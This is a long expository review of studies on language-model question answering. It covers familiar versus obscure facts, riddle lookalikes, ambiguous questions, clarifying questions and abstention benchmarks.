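Difficult phrasing had much less effect in a study of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are often simple questions worded indirectly. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) gave 529,939 clues from 41 seasons to Qwen2.5 14B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. It answered 67 percent correctly. The show assigns higher dollar values to harder clues, but accuracy fell only from 71 percent on easy clues to 66 percent on medium and 64 percent on hard ones. Accuracy was lower for wordplay (58 percent) and for the deliberately indirect clues of the final round (48 percent).

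Noever and McKee conclude that models now handle convoluted phrasing almost effortlessly. Their data support this only indirectly, because a clue's dollar value reflects both its wording and how obscure the fact is, and they did not measure the wording separately. They also did not check whether wrong answers came from misreading or lack of knowledge. Neither caused much trouble for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which correctly answered 96 percent of a random sample of 300 clues and 95 percent of another 300 that aired after its training data ended.

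The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Watson and colleagues also found that some features that confuse people, such as rare words and superlatives, made little difference to the model. The details in a quiz clue usually all point to the same answer, so a model can overlook one and still get it right. In the explorer question, each condition rules out some candidates, so a model that overlooks only the birthplace condition can list Drake.

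## Do models do better or worse on familiar questions?

Language models recall facts about well-known subjects more reliably than facts about obscure ones. However, when a question closely resembles a famous one, a model may give the famous question's answer, even if a small change in wording makes that answer wrong.

### Measuring familiarity

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate how often a subject appears in it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. An earlier question set, EntityQuestions, used the number of Wikipedia links instead.

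Both measures rate the popularity of a question's subject rather than of the fact it asks for. Page views give the same score to questions about a famous physicist's profession and father, even though many texts about the physicist state the profession and few name the father. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024) describes a dataset called WitQA, whose makers addressed this by counting how often the subject and the relation being asked about occur together.

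### Recalling rare facts without a search

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 precise questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and put them into templates such as "Who was the director of [film]?" The largest of the ten models they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly but only 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 16 percent and one with 6 billion scored 15.

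Popularity mattered less when a model could guess the answer. A place's name often hints at its country, so models usually named the right country even for obscure places. Questions about directors or authors contain fewer hints, and popularity had more effect on accuracy there.

These results are for models from 2022. In September and October 2026, *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models to list, without searching, everything they knew about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. Most of these subjects were probably obscure, since half the articles in the full set of 10,000 had 311 words or fewer. Another model compared the lists with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. The table gives selected results.

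| Model | Reference facts that the list covers | Listed facts that the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 88.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.9% | 92.8% |

No model covered more than 35 percent of the reference facts, but the models may have been able to produce more. The prompt suggested that 5 or 10 facts might be enough for a little-known subject, while the reference lists averaged 110. The models also differed in how readily they answered. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects. At high effort, it did so for only 15. Its coverage rose from 17.2 to 30.6 percent, but the share of its facts that were supported fell from 85.3 to 76.9 percent.

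The support rates probably overstate how well these models would answer precise questions about the same subjects. A model that writes its own list can leave out a date it is unsure of, but someone who asks for that date needs it.

Giordano and Razniewski also gave three models the names of 100 things that don't exist, such as a Dresden subway, and instructed them to return an empty list for an unknown subject. GPT-5.4 still invented facts about 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. DeepSeek invented the most facts per subject, roughly 45, compared with ten for GPT-5.4 and seven for Llama.

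### Looking up rare facts

A search can supply facts a model doesn't know, but it can also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search along with each PopQA question and compared its answers with the ones it gave without the paragraph.

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
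|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Giving GPT-3 a paragraph found by search corrected 17 percent of the answers and spoiled 10 percent, for a net gain of seven points. When an answer was spoiled, the search had usually found the wrong text. The gains were largest for obscure subjects, and for popular ones GPT-3 did as well or better without the search. Searching only when the subject fell below a popularity threshold therefore worked better than searching for every question. Current assistants can search several times and read more than one paragraph, so the 10 percent is not an estimate of how often a search misleads them.

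What a model knows may also affect the search. In query expansion, a language model adds words to a query before the search engine runs it. For example, the model might add the founder's likely name to the query "Who founded this company?" If the name is wrong, the engine looks for pages about the wrong person.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, studied unfamiliar and ambiguous queries separately. They identified the unfamiliar queries by having GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B answer each one and checking the answers. They then scored, from 0 to 100, how well a search engine ranked relevant documents in its first ten results. On a set of Bing queries, adding Llama's draft answer to the query raised the score by 4.0 points for queries Llama had answered correctly in the earlier check and lowered it by 1.1 points for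 the rest.

Part of this gap may come from different starting scores. The plain search scored 27.2 on the queries Llama couldn't answer and 20.1 on those it could, which left less room for improvement on the unfamiliar ones. On a set of trivia questions, where the starting scores were nearly equal, the draft answers added 3.2 points for unfamiliar queries and 3.9 for familiar ones.

When Llama lacked the knowledge, adding keywords or a draft answer to the search query helped with "how" questions but not with "who" and "what" questions. Abe and colleagues point out that answers to "who" and "what" questions often contain names, which search engines weight heavily. Having the model rephrase the query was safer because rephrasing doesn't require knowing the answer.

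Expansion failed differently on ambiguous queries. When several subjects shared a name, the researchers ranked them by Wikipedia page views. Expansion generally helped, or at least did no harm, when the searcher meant the most popular subject, but it worked less well for the others. Even when a model has accurate information about the most popular subject, it can steer the search away from the one the user meant.

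### Riddles with the trick removed

Something similar happens when a question looks like a famous riddle. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a lookalike that has no trick and needs only a literal reading.

In one of the original riddles, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, and one father says that everyone can have one. This is possible if there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. The grandfather's son counts as both a father and a son.

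In the lookalike riddle, the two fathers and two sons catch four fish. If everyone gets one and none are left over, there must be four people, and two fathers and two sons can be four different people. The famous answer of a grandfather, father and son no longer fits, because three people would leave one fish over.

Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The researchers also tested 100 adults, each of whom answered three riddles and three lookalikes. The table gives the share of correct answers, counting any logically valid solution as correct.

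| Who answered | Genuine riddles | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

In 90.8 percent of their errors on the lookalikes, the models answered as if the question contained a trick when it didn't. Overall accuracy ranged from 58.5 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model that scored higher than people on the lookalikes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on genuine riddles and lowest on lookalikes, so a high score on well-known questions doesn't guarantee careful reading.

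The comparison with people is imperfect because the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training, while most participants apparently hadn't seen them before. The researchers discarded only 8 of the 600 human answers because the participant already knew the riddle. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people who know the famous version would do on the lookalike.

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

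An earlier study found the same weakness in logic and mathematics. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) rewrote 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious and called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the originals describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or changes it by three. For all the chameleons to become one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three.

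The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it adapted the long argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned the simple pairing.

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3 to 19.6 percent. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. Many answers, including 76 of GPT-4o's 97 and 38 of o1's, contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. o1 gave 22 wrong answers that repeated the original solution almost exactly.

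These rates are higher than they would be for arbitrary edits because the puzzle writers had instructions to check that large models still used the original solution or answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't.

The researchers also reworded 64 of the unpuzzles to test whether the models could handle the simpler logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

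| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better on the reworded version, which Malek and colleagues take as evidence that the familiar text caused errors. But the selection process favoured this result. The writers kept unpuzzles that fooled models, while a rewording was accepted only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Some improvement would therefore be likely even if memorisation had no effect.

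*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The strongest models solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 and GPT-4o 29.5. Some of these variants are less simple than the unpuzzles. In one, a dog crosses a river on a day too hot for ice without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. A model that gets this wrong may only have missed a new trick.

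Models can also make false claims to support a recalled answer. In a well-known riddle, the safest room is the one with lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. In a variant where the lions haven't eaten for three days, one model still chose their room and said that lions can't survive that long without food or water.

Reasoning models did better in both studies but still made mistakes. On the 149 variants, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. The two models may also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

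This makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the riddles harder to interpret. Fascendini and colleagues write that none of the nine models used extended reasoning, but they report turning it off only for Qwen3.5. Malek and colleagues classify an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a reasoning model. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned by default before answering, that could help explain its lead.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

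Wording can mislead a model even when the question isn't famous. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether models link a subject area with a sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun.

The researchers deliberately created a link between sentence pattern and type of fact. They further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on facts from Wikipedia, using a different pattern for each type. A sentence about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", while facts about musical or literary genre had another pattern. The wording was neutral, so it gave no clue to the type of fact.

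The researchers then changed the words but kept the pattern, paraphrased the sentence in a new pattern, or put the fact into a pattern from another subject area. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed the fact correctly.

| Change to the words | Version for the fact's own area | Version for another area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
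| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase in a new pattern | 84% | 50% |
| Random words of the same type | 13% | 24% |

In the first row, the model often failed to complete a fact it had learned when the sentence had the pattern of another area. The antonyms made no difference within the fact's own area, even though they changed the meaning. The same reliance on sentence patterns could lead a model to answer "France" to an ordinary question about food in Paris.

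However, the pattern alone was usually not enough to produce a correct answer. When random words replaced the original ones, accuracy fell to between 13 and 24 percent across the three model sizes. Zewe's MIT news article about the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, suggests a stronger effect. It says that models often still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense, and gives "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" as an example that might produce "France".

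The evidence on models without this special training is weaker. When asked whether a tweet was positive or negative, GPT-4o was right 69 percent of the time with synonyms in familiar templates and 36 percent with synonyms in unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. This alone would tend to produce a gap, because it puts the model's successes in one group and its failures in the other. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model's training included these templates. They did not test any reasoning models.

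### Why do models give the famous answer?

The most direct explanation is that models have memorised the famous question and its answer. Fascendini and colleagues tested this by giving each model the first 40 percent of every genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve its lookalike.

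A model can memorise riddles and still solve their lookalikes. Gemini reproduced as many riddles as Claude but solved 86 percent of the lookalikes, compared with Claude's 35 percent. The difference must come from how the models use the memorised answer, such as whether they check it against the question.

A model might also assume that the user has mistyped the famous question, which can be reasonable. Suppose a share r of the people who send this kind of message mean the famous riddle, and a slip turns it into this exact wording with probability s. Let a be the share who really mean the altered question. The probability that the message contains a slip is then

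rs ÷ (rs + a)

Suppose 99 percent of people mean to ask the famous riddle, one in a thousand of them types the altered version by mistake, and the other 1 percent mean to ask the altered version. Then the probability that someone who types the altered version meant the famous one is about 9 percent. If only one person in a thousand means to ask the altered version, the probability is about 50 percent. So guessing that the person meant the famous riddle makes sense only when deliberate variations are very rare or the mistake is very common.

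The wording of one Phantom Recall puzzle does look like a mistake. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction". Nobody can pick a specified direction at random, so a careful person might also suspect an error. As written, the ants all go the same way and the probability of a collision is zero, whereas in the classic version each ant picks a direction at random and the probability is 75 percent. Three models answered 75 percent, and one of them explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which lets the user correct the assumption.

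Other lookalikes are too different from the original riddles to be typing errors. A famous riddle describes something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish. The answer is a map. The lookalike reads "I have cities, houses, forests, trees, water, and fish." Nobody would drop all three negations by accident, so a model that still answers "a map" is not correcting a typing error.

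The form of a riddle may also lead a model to expect a trick. Almost every riddle in the training data has one, so looking for it is usually right. Many of the lookalikes also end with "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues respond that even if this is a rational inference, the model has still failed to check whether the content calls for a trick. Their human results support this, since people saw the same closing question and mostly gave the literal answer.

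Memorised text seems to affect models' answers more than a question's form does. Models did better on the reworded unpuzzles even though these still looked like puzzles, but the selection process weakens this evidence. In the sentence-pattern experiment, models seldom gave the right answer when the right pattern was filled with random words. The memorisation test also links errors to particular riddles, whereas an expectation about riddles in general should affect well-known and little-known ones alike.

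Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in these tests. A fair test of whether they read more carefully would need newly altered riddles and puzzles, because the existing altered versions are now online too and a model could have memorised their answers.

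## What do models do when a question has more than one reading?

A careful model can find the one correct reading of an altered riddle, but many ordinary questions have several, and a model can't determine which one the person meant through care alone. Su and Cardie (2026) sort such questions into six types in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
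| Time | The year or date | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several unrelated characters share |
| Version | Which form of one work | "Who played Annie?", when the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses |
| Scope | How broad or detailed the answer should be | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could mean a continent, a front or a single battle |
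| Meaning | What the words themselves mean | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could ask for a literal translation or for the flower that serves as the symbol |
| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", when the US and UK dates differ |

The types overlap. For example, "Who was the president?" specifies neither a country nor a year. The time and place examples leave out necessary details, whereas the problem with the flower question is its wording.

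### How many questions are ambiguous?

Many later studies use the dataset from *AmbigQA* (2020), which contains 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The task is to find every plausible answer to a question and write a more specific version of the question for each answer. More than half of the questions had more than one plausible answer. In Su and Cardie's random sample of 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 specific versions each.

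People discover many of the extra readings only through research. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not know that it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. Most people who ask probably want the second date. The figure of one half counts all questions with a second reading, but a model that always chose the obvious reading would misunderstand far fewer than half of the people asking.

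The labels also contain mistakes. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found that the lists of answers were often incomplete or noisy, and put together a cleaner set of 100 questions by hand.

### Four ways to respond

Tang and colleagues use the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" It was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that knows both films can respond in four ways:

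1. **Guess silently:** "Scarlett Johansson."
2. **State an assumption and answer:** "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson."
3. **Answer each reading:** "Sterling Holloway in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016."
4. **Ask a clarifying question:** "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?"

Which is best depends mainly on how likely the likeliest reading is. Suppose that a question has two readings, that the model knows both answers, and that the person means the likelier reading with probability p. The following payoffs are invented:

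- The answer the person wanted is worth 10 points.
- An answer to the other reading costs 10 points if the person takes it for the one they wanted.
- Sending another message costs the person 3 points.
- Reading a stated assumption costs 0.5 points, and reading a second answer costs 1.

A silent guess then has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the model states its assumption, the person notices a wrong guess and writes back, so the expected value is 10 − 0.5 − 3(1 − p), or 6.5 + 3p. The table lists the expected value of each response.

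| Response | Formula | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 20p − 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 | **9.8** |
| State an assumption | 6.5 + 3p | 8 | 8.6 | **9.2** | 9.5 |
| Answer both readings | 9 | **9** | **9** | 9 | 9 |
| Ask | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Answering both readings is best when p is below 83 percent, stating an assumption is best from 83 to 97 percent, and giving the answer alone is best above 97 percent.

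The last threshold is so high because stating an assumption is cheap. Write v for the value of the right answer, h for the harm of being misled, m for the cost of another message and s for the cost of reading the assumption. A silent guess beats a stated one when

p > 1 − s ÷ (v + h − m)

which here is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 17, or about 0.97. If a wrong answer did no harm beyond being useless (h = 0), the threshold would fall to 93 percent. If it cost 100 points, as a wrong dose of medicine might, the threshold would rise to 99.5 percent.

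With these values, asking the user which reading they meant is never the best option when there are two readings, but it can be when there are many. If ten readings are equally likely, answering all ten is worth 1, answering with a stated assumption is worth 6.8, and asking is worth 7. "What's the capital?" has many readings. For Apple's revenue, naming the fiscal year in the answer is enough.

The case for asking is also stronger if people skim. If one person in five missed the stated assumption and mistook a wrong answer for the right one, asking would beat stating an assumption whenever p was below about 61 percent. With only two readings, though, answering both would still be better.

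*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores models differently. A model gets 1 point for identifying the intended reading and 0 for a wrong one. It loses a little for every token it writes, and more for unhelpful or redundant questions. A confident wrong answer therefore scores no worse than a useless one, and the score doesn't account for the time the person spends replying. The researchers also removed questions with one overwhelmingly likely reading, then picked the intended reading at random, with equal probability for each. Clarifying questions are most useful under these conditions, so a model that does well on this benchmark could still ask too many questions in ordinary use.

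### How often do models ask?

Su and Cardie gave their 1,000 questions to ten older models: six from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Claude models and two small Qwen models. (They give the Claude version as 3.5 in the text but 4.5 in one table.) GPT-5 nano labelled each reply by whether it contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

Seven of the ten models answered ambiguous questions more than 95 percent of the time, and the lowest rate was 86 percent. Clarifying questions appeared in 4.9 percent of replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2.3 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and under 2 percent from every other model. When the researchers supplied Wikipedia passages with the questions, the average rate of clarifying questions across the ten models fell from 1.2 to 0.4 percent. The passages made answers more accurate, but they can't show which reading the person intended.

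These numbers don't show how many of the answers were silent guesses. The labels have no category for a stated assumption or for a reply that covers several readings, so "Scarlett Johansson" and "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" would both count as direct answers. Su and Cardie also describe the task as answering the question directly, which may have discouraged models from asking for clarification. The labels are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5 percent of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked for clarification on only 0.3 percent, so at least 99.2 percent of its replies should have been labeled as only an answer, but the reported figure is 91.7 percent. With errors of that size, differences of a few tenths of a point between models aren't meaningful.

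### Do the models know that a question is ambiguous?

In a second experiment in *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie asked the same models directly whether each question was ambiguous. Most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions. Since the models almost never asked for clarification when answering, Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it.

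But a model could get a high score on ambiguous questions by calling every question ambiguous. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of ambiguous questions that a model calls ambiguous and the share of clear questions that it calls clear. Random guessing would average 50 percent. The table shows results without passages for six of the ten models. The averages are calculated from Su and Cardie's figures.

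| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called clear | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% |

The ten models' balanced accuracy ranged from 51 to 62 percent, and from 51 to 67 percent with passages. Six of the ten labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled 65 percent of the specific versions ambiguous, although annotators had written each to have one answer.

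So it is too strong to say that these models knew which questions were ambiguous. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about roughly 654 of the 1,000 questions, including 220 that were labeled clear. Some of the labels are probably wrong, because annotators can miss a reading that a model finds. The instructions also defined ambiguity broadly, as anything that could refer to different entities, periods or contexts. Both problems would make the models look worse than they are. But even with a generous allowance for them, the models' judgments are a weak signal of ambiguity, and a developer who made models act on those judgments would mostly replace silent guesses with unnecessary questions.

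Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to ask for clarification more often when a question was ambiguous, doing so for 2.3 percent of ambiguous questions and 0.2 percent of clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9 percent of ambiguous questions and 5.4 percent of clear ones, and Qwen2.5 14B also asked more often about clear questions.

### Newer models also answer first

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran a separate conversation for each of the 3,649 readings of 1,142 ambiguous questions from *AmbigQA*. GPT-5 played the user, who had one reading in mind and revealed it only if the model asked a relevant question or answered a different reading. The model was not told that the question was ambiguous.

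GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 usually answered in their first turn. GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Opus 4.6 made 0.88. These wrong assumptions tended to follow a default, such as the United States over the United Kingdom or a film over a radio programme. GPT-5.4 made no wrong assumptions and asked no repeated or irrelevant questions in 31.8 percent of its conversations, compared with 30.5 percent for Opus 4.6.

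The arithmetic of the test largely explains those two figures. A model that never asks and always gives the same correct answer for one reading will match exactly one reading per question, which is 1,142 of 3,649, or 31.3 percent. Dutta and colleagues suggest that a higher clean rate reflects a better ability to infer what the user meant, but the test gave models almost nothing to infer it from. Real users also don't divide evenly among the readings. If most of them mean the obvious one, the same behaviour would satisfy many more than a third.

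None of these tests measures how people divide between readings, which is the p in the payoff example. Su and Cardie, Dutta and colleagues, and Ta and colleagues all work from lists of possible readings that don't record how many people meant each one. The tests can therefore show that models guess, but they show little about how often the guess is a bad one.

Even after the simulated user had corrected any wrong assumption, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in only 63 percent of conversations and Opus 4.6 in 65 percent. In many of the other conversations, the model may have lacked the necessary knowledge. Dutta and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.4 to respond with a clarifying question whenever it detected ambiguity, which reduced wrong assumptions but made conversations much longer.

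### Missing information and reasoning models

Some underspecified questions have too many possible answers to list. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't give. A model can explain how to calculate the dose from her weight or ask what she weighs, but any single figure would be a guess.

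AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Two of its six categories concern missing information. Questions with an underspecified context lack a background detail that the answer depends on, and questions with an underspecified intent leave it unclear what the person wants. Kirichenko and colleagues count clarifying questions and caveats as abstention, as well as "I don't know". They mainly report recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

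The tests covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers and close to zero on a medical set. Model size made little difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built on, DeepSeek-R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24 percent less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the training had made them more accurate. For these subjects, the researchers had taken published problems and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a baker who makes 12 loaves and sells 5 would become "How many loaves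 are left?" The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the problem. They may sometimes have recalled the original, since some of these problems come from well-known test sets.

Increasing s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy on answerable problems. On problems with missing information, its abstention stayed about the same in one dataset and got worse in another. Varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

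Reasoning models often expressed doubt while they worked and then gave a definite final answer. This is some evidence that models notice problems they don't mention in their answers, but it has the same weakness as the yes-or-no judgements above. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstention both on questions where the model should have abstained and on questions where it should have answered. The effect was strongest in models like s1.1, which were trained to write "Wait" and question their own work. A model that expresses doubt about nearly every question can't use that doubt to decide when to stop and ask.

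*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separately scores whether a reply notices the missing condition and whether it abstains. The loss of abstention may also depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficiency improved abstention on AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with a missing fact. The 2025 result therefore applies to two particular training recipes and doesn't show that every reasoning model guesses more than its predecessor.

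### Detecting ambiguity from unstable answers

If a model can't reliably judge whether a question is ambiguous, its behaviour may be more informative. One test is to rephrase the question several times and see whether the answers change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, point out a flaw in the usual version of this test, in which a language model writes the paraphrases. The model has to interpret the question to paraphrase it, and may settle on one reading. All the paraphrases then share that reading, so comparing the answers doesn't reveal the ambiguity.

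Their own method, published in October 2026, uses edits that require no understanding:

1. Apply fixed rules to the question. One rule swaps a word for a common synonym from a dictionary, another turns "who's" into "who is", another replaces "who" with "which person", and another puts "Hey so" in front.
2. Collect the model's answers to the original question and to every edited version.
3. Compare the answers in pairs, using a small model that judges whether two statements agree.
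4. Turn the amount of disagreement into one score. A high score suggests that the question is ambiguous.

A second version needs access to the model's internals to find the words that most influence the answer. It then replaces, masks or deletes only those words.

Chen and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. On two sets of questions about pictures, the rule-based version reached 0.75 to 0.79 on the first, depending on the model, but only 0.56 to 0.60 on the second. On questions from *AmbigQA*, the two versions ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across three small open models. These questions came with a long Wikipedia passage, which probably kept the answers stable whatever the wording.

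A direct test supported the argument about paraphrasing. When a language model paraphrased the first set of picture questions instead, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64. The answers also varied less than when the researchers asked the original question repeatedly.

On the same picture questions, the rule-based version with Gemma 3 27B missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones as ambiguous. In nearly all the misses, the ambiguity was in what a word such as "it" or "that" referred to, and in many of them the model kept choosing the same object. Of the 46 wrongly flagged questions, 22 were counting questions, where the answers changed because the model couldn't count the objects reliably.

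A stable answer can therefore mean that the question is clear or that the model always defaults to one reading. The second case is more dangerous, because a model that defaults to the American version of a programme will do so confidently for British users too. An unstable answer can likewise result from gaps in the model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues also fed the differing answers back to a small Qwen model and had it answer again. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the ambiguous *AmbigQA* questions and by 18 points on the clear ones, which suggests that the method detects uncertainty in general, not only ambiguity.

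### Ambiguity relative to the model

Tang and colleagues observe that a question can be ambiguous for one model but not for another. They write W(x) for the set of all correct answers to a question x, and M(x) for the correct answers that a particular model can give. For the snake question, W(x) contains Holloway and Johansson. If a model has learned only about the 2016 film, its M(x) contains only Johansson. A question has world ambiguity if W(x) has more than one member, and model ambiguity if M(x) does.

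Their method, CircleClar, also from October 2026, estimates M(x) without looking inside the model:

1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer, and pool the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model write a more specific question that the answer would fit, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?"
3. Put each specific question to the model several times.
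4. Keep an answer only if the model returns to it reliably.

The model abstains if no answers are left, answers if one is left, and asks for clarification if there are two or more.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on four models, up to GPT-5.5, with trivia questions and database queries. They scored how well the recovered answers matched M(x), with 100 being a perfect match. CircleClar came first in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the trivia questions, it always beat a single request for all plausible answers, but the advantage shrank as models got stronger. On the standard *AmbigQA* questions, the advantage was about 22 points for Qwen3 30B, 8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 2 for GPT-5.5. With five initial lists, three candidate answers and five repeats of each specific question, CircleClar needs 23 model calls to decide how to answer one question. For the strongest models, asking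 once for all plausible answers may be good enough.

The check catches answers that the model made up on the spot, but it can't catch a false belief, because the model will give the same wrong answer every time.

The rule for a single answer is also debatable from the user's side. A model with information only about the 2016 film would reply "Scarlett Johansson", which is the wrong name for someone who grew up with the 1967 cartoon. The model can't offer Holloway, but its reply can specify the film, and the payoff example suggests that it nearly always should. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings the model can identify but not answer, such as an earlier film whose cast it can't name. In that case, the most useful reply would give one name and state that the other is missing.

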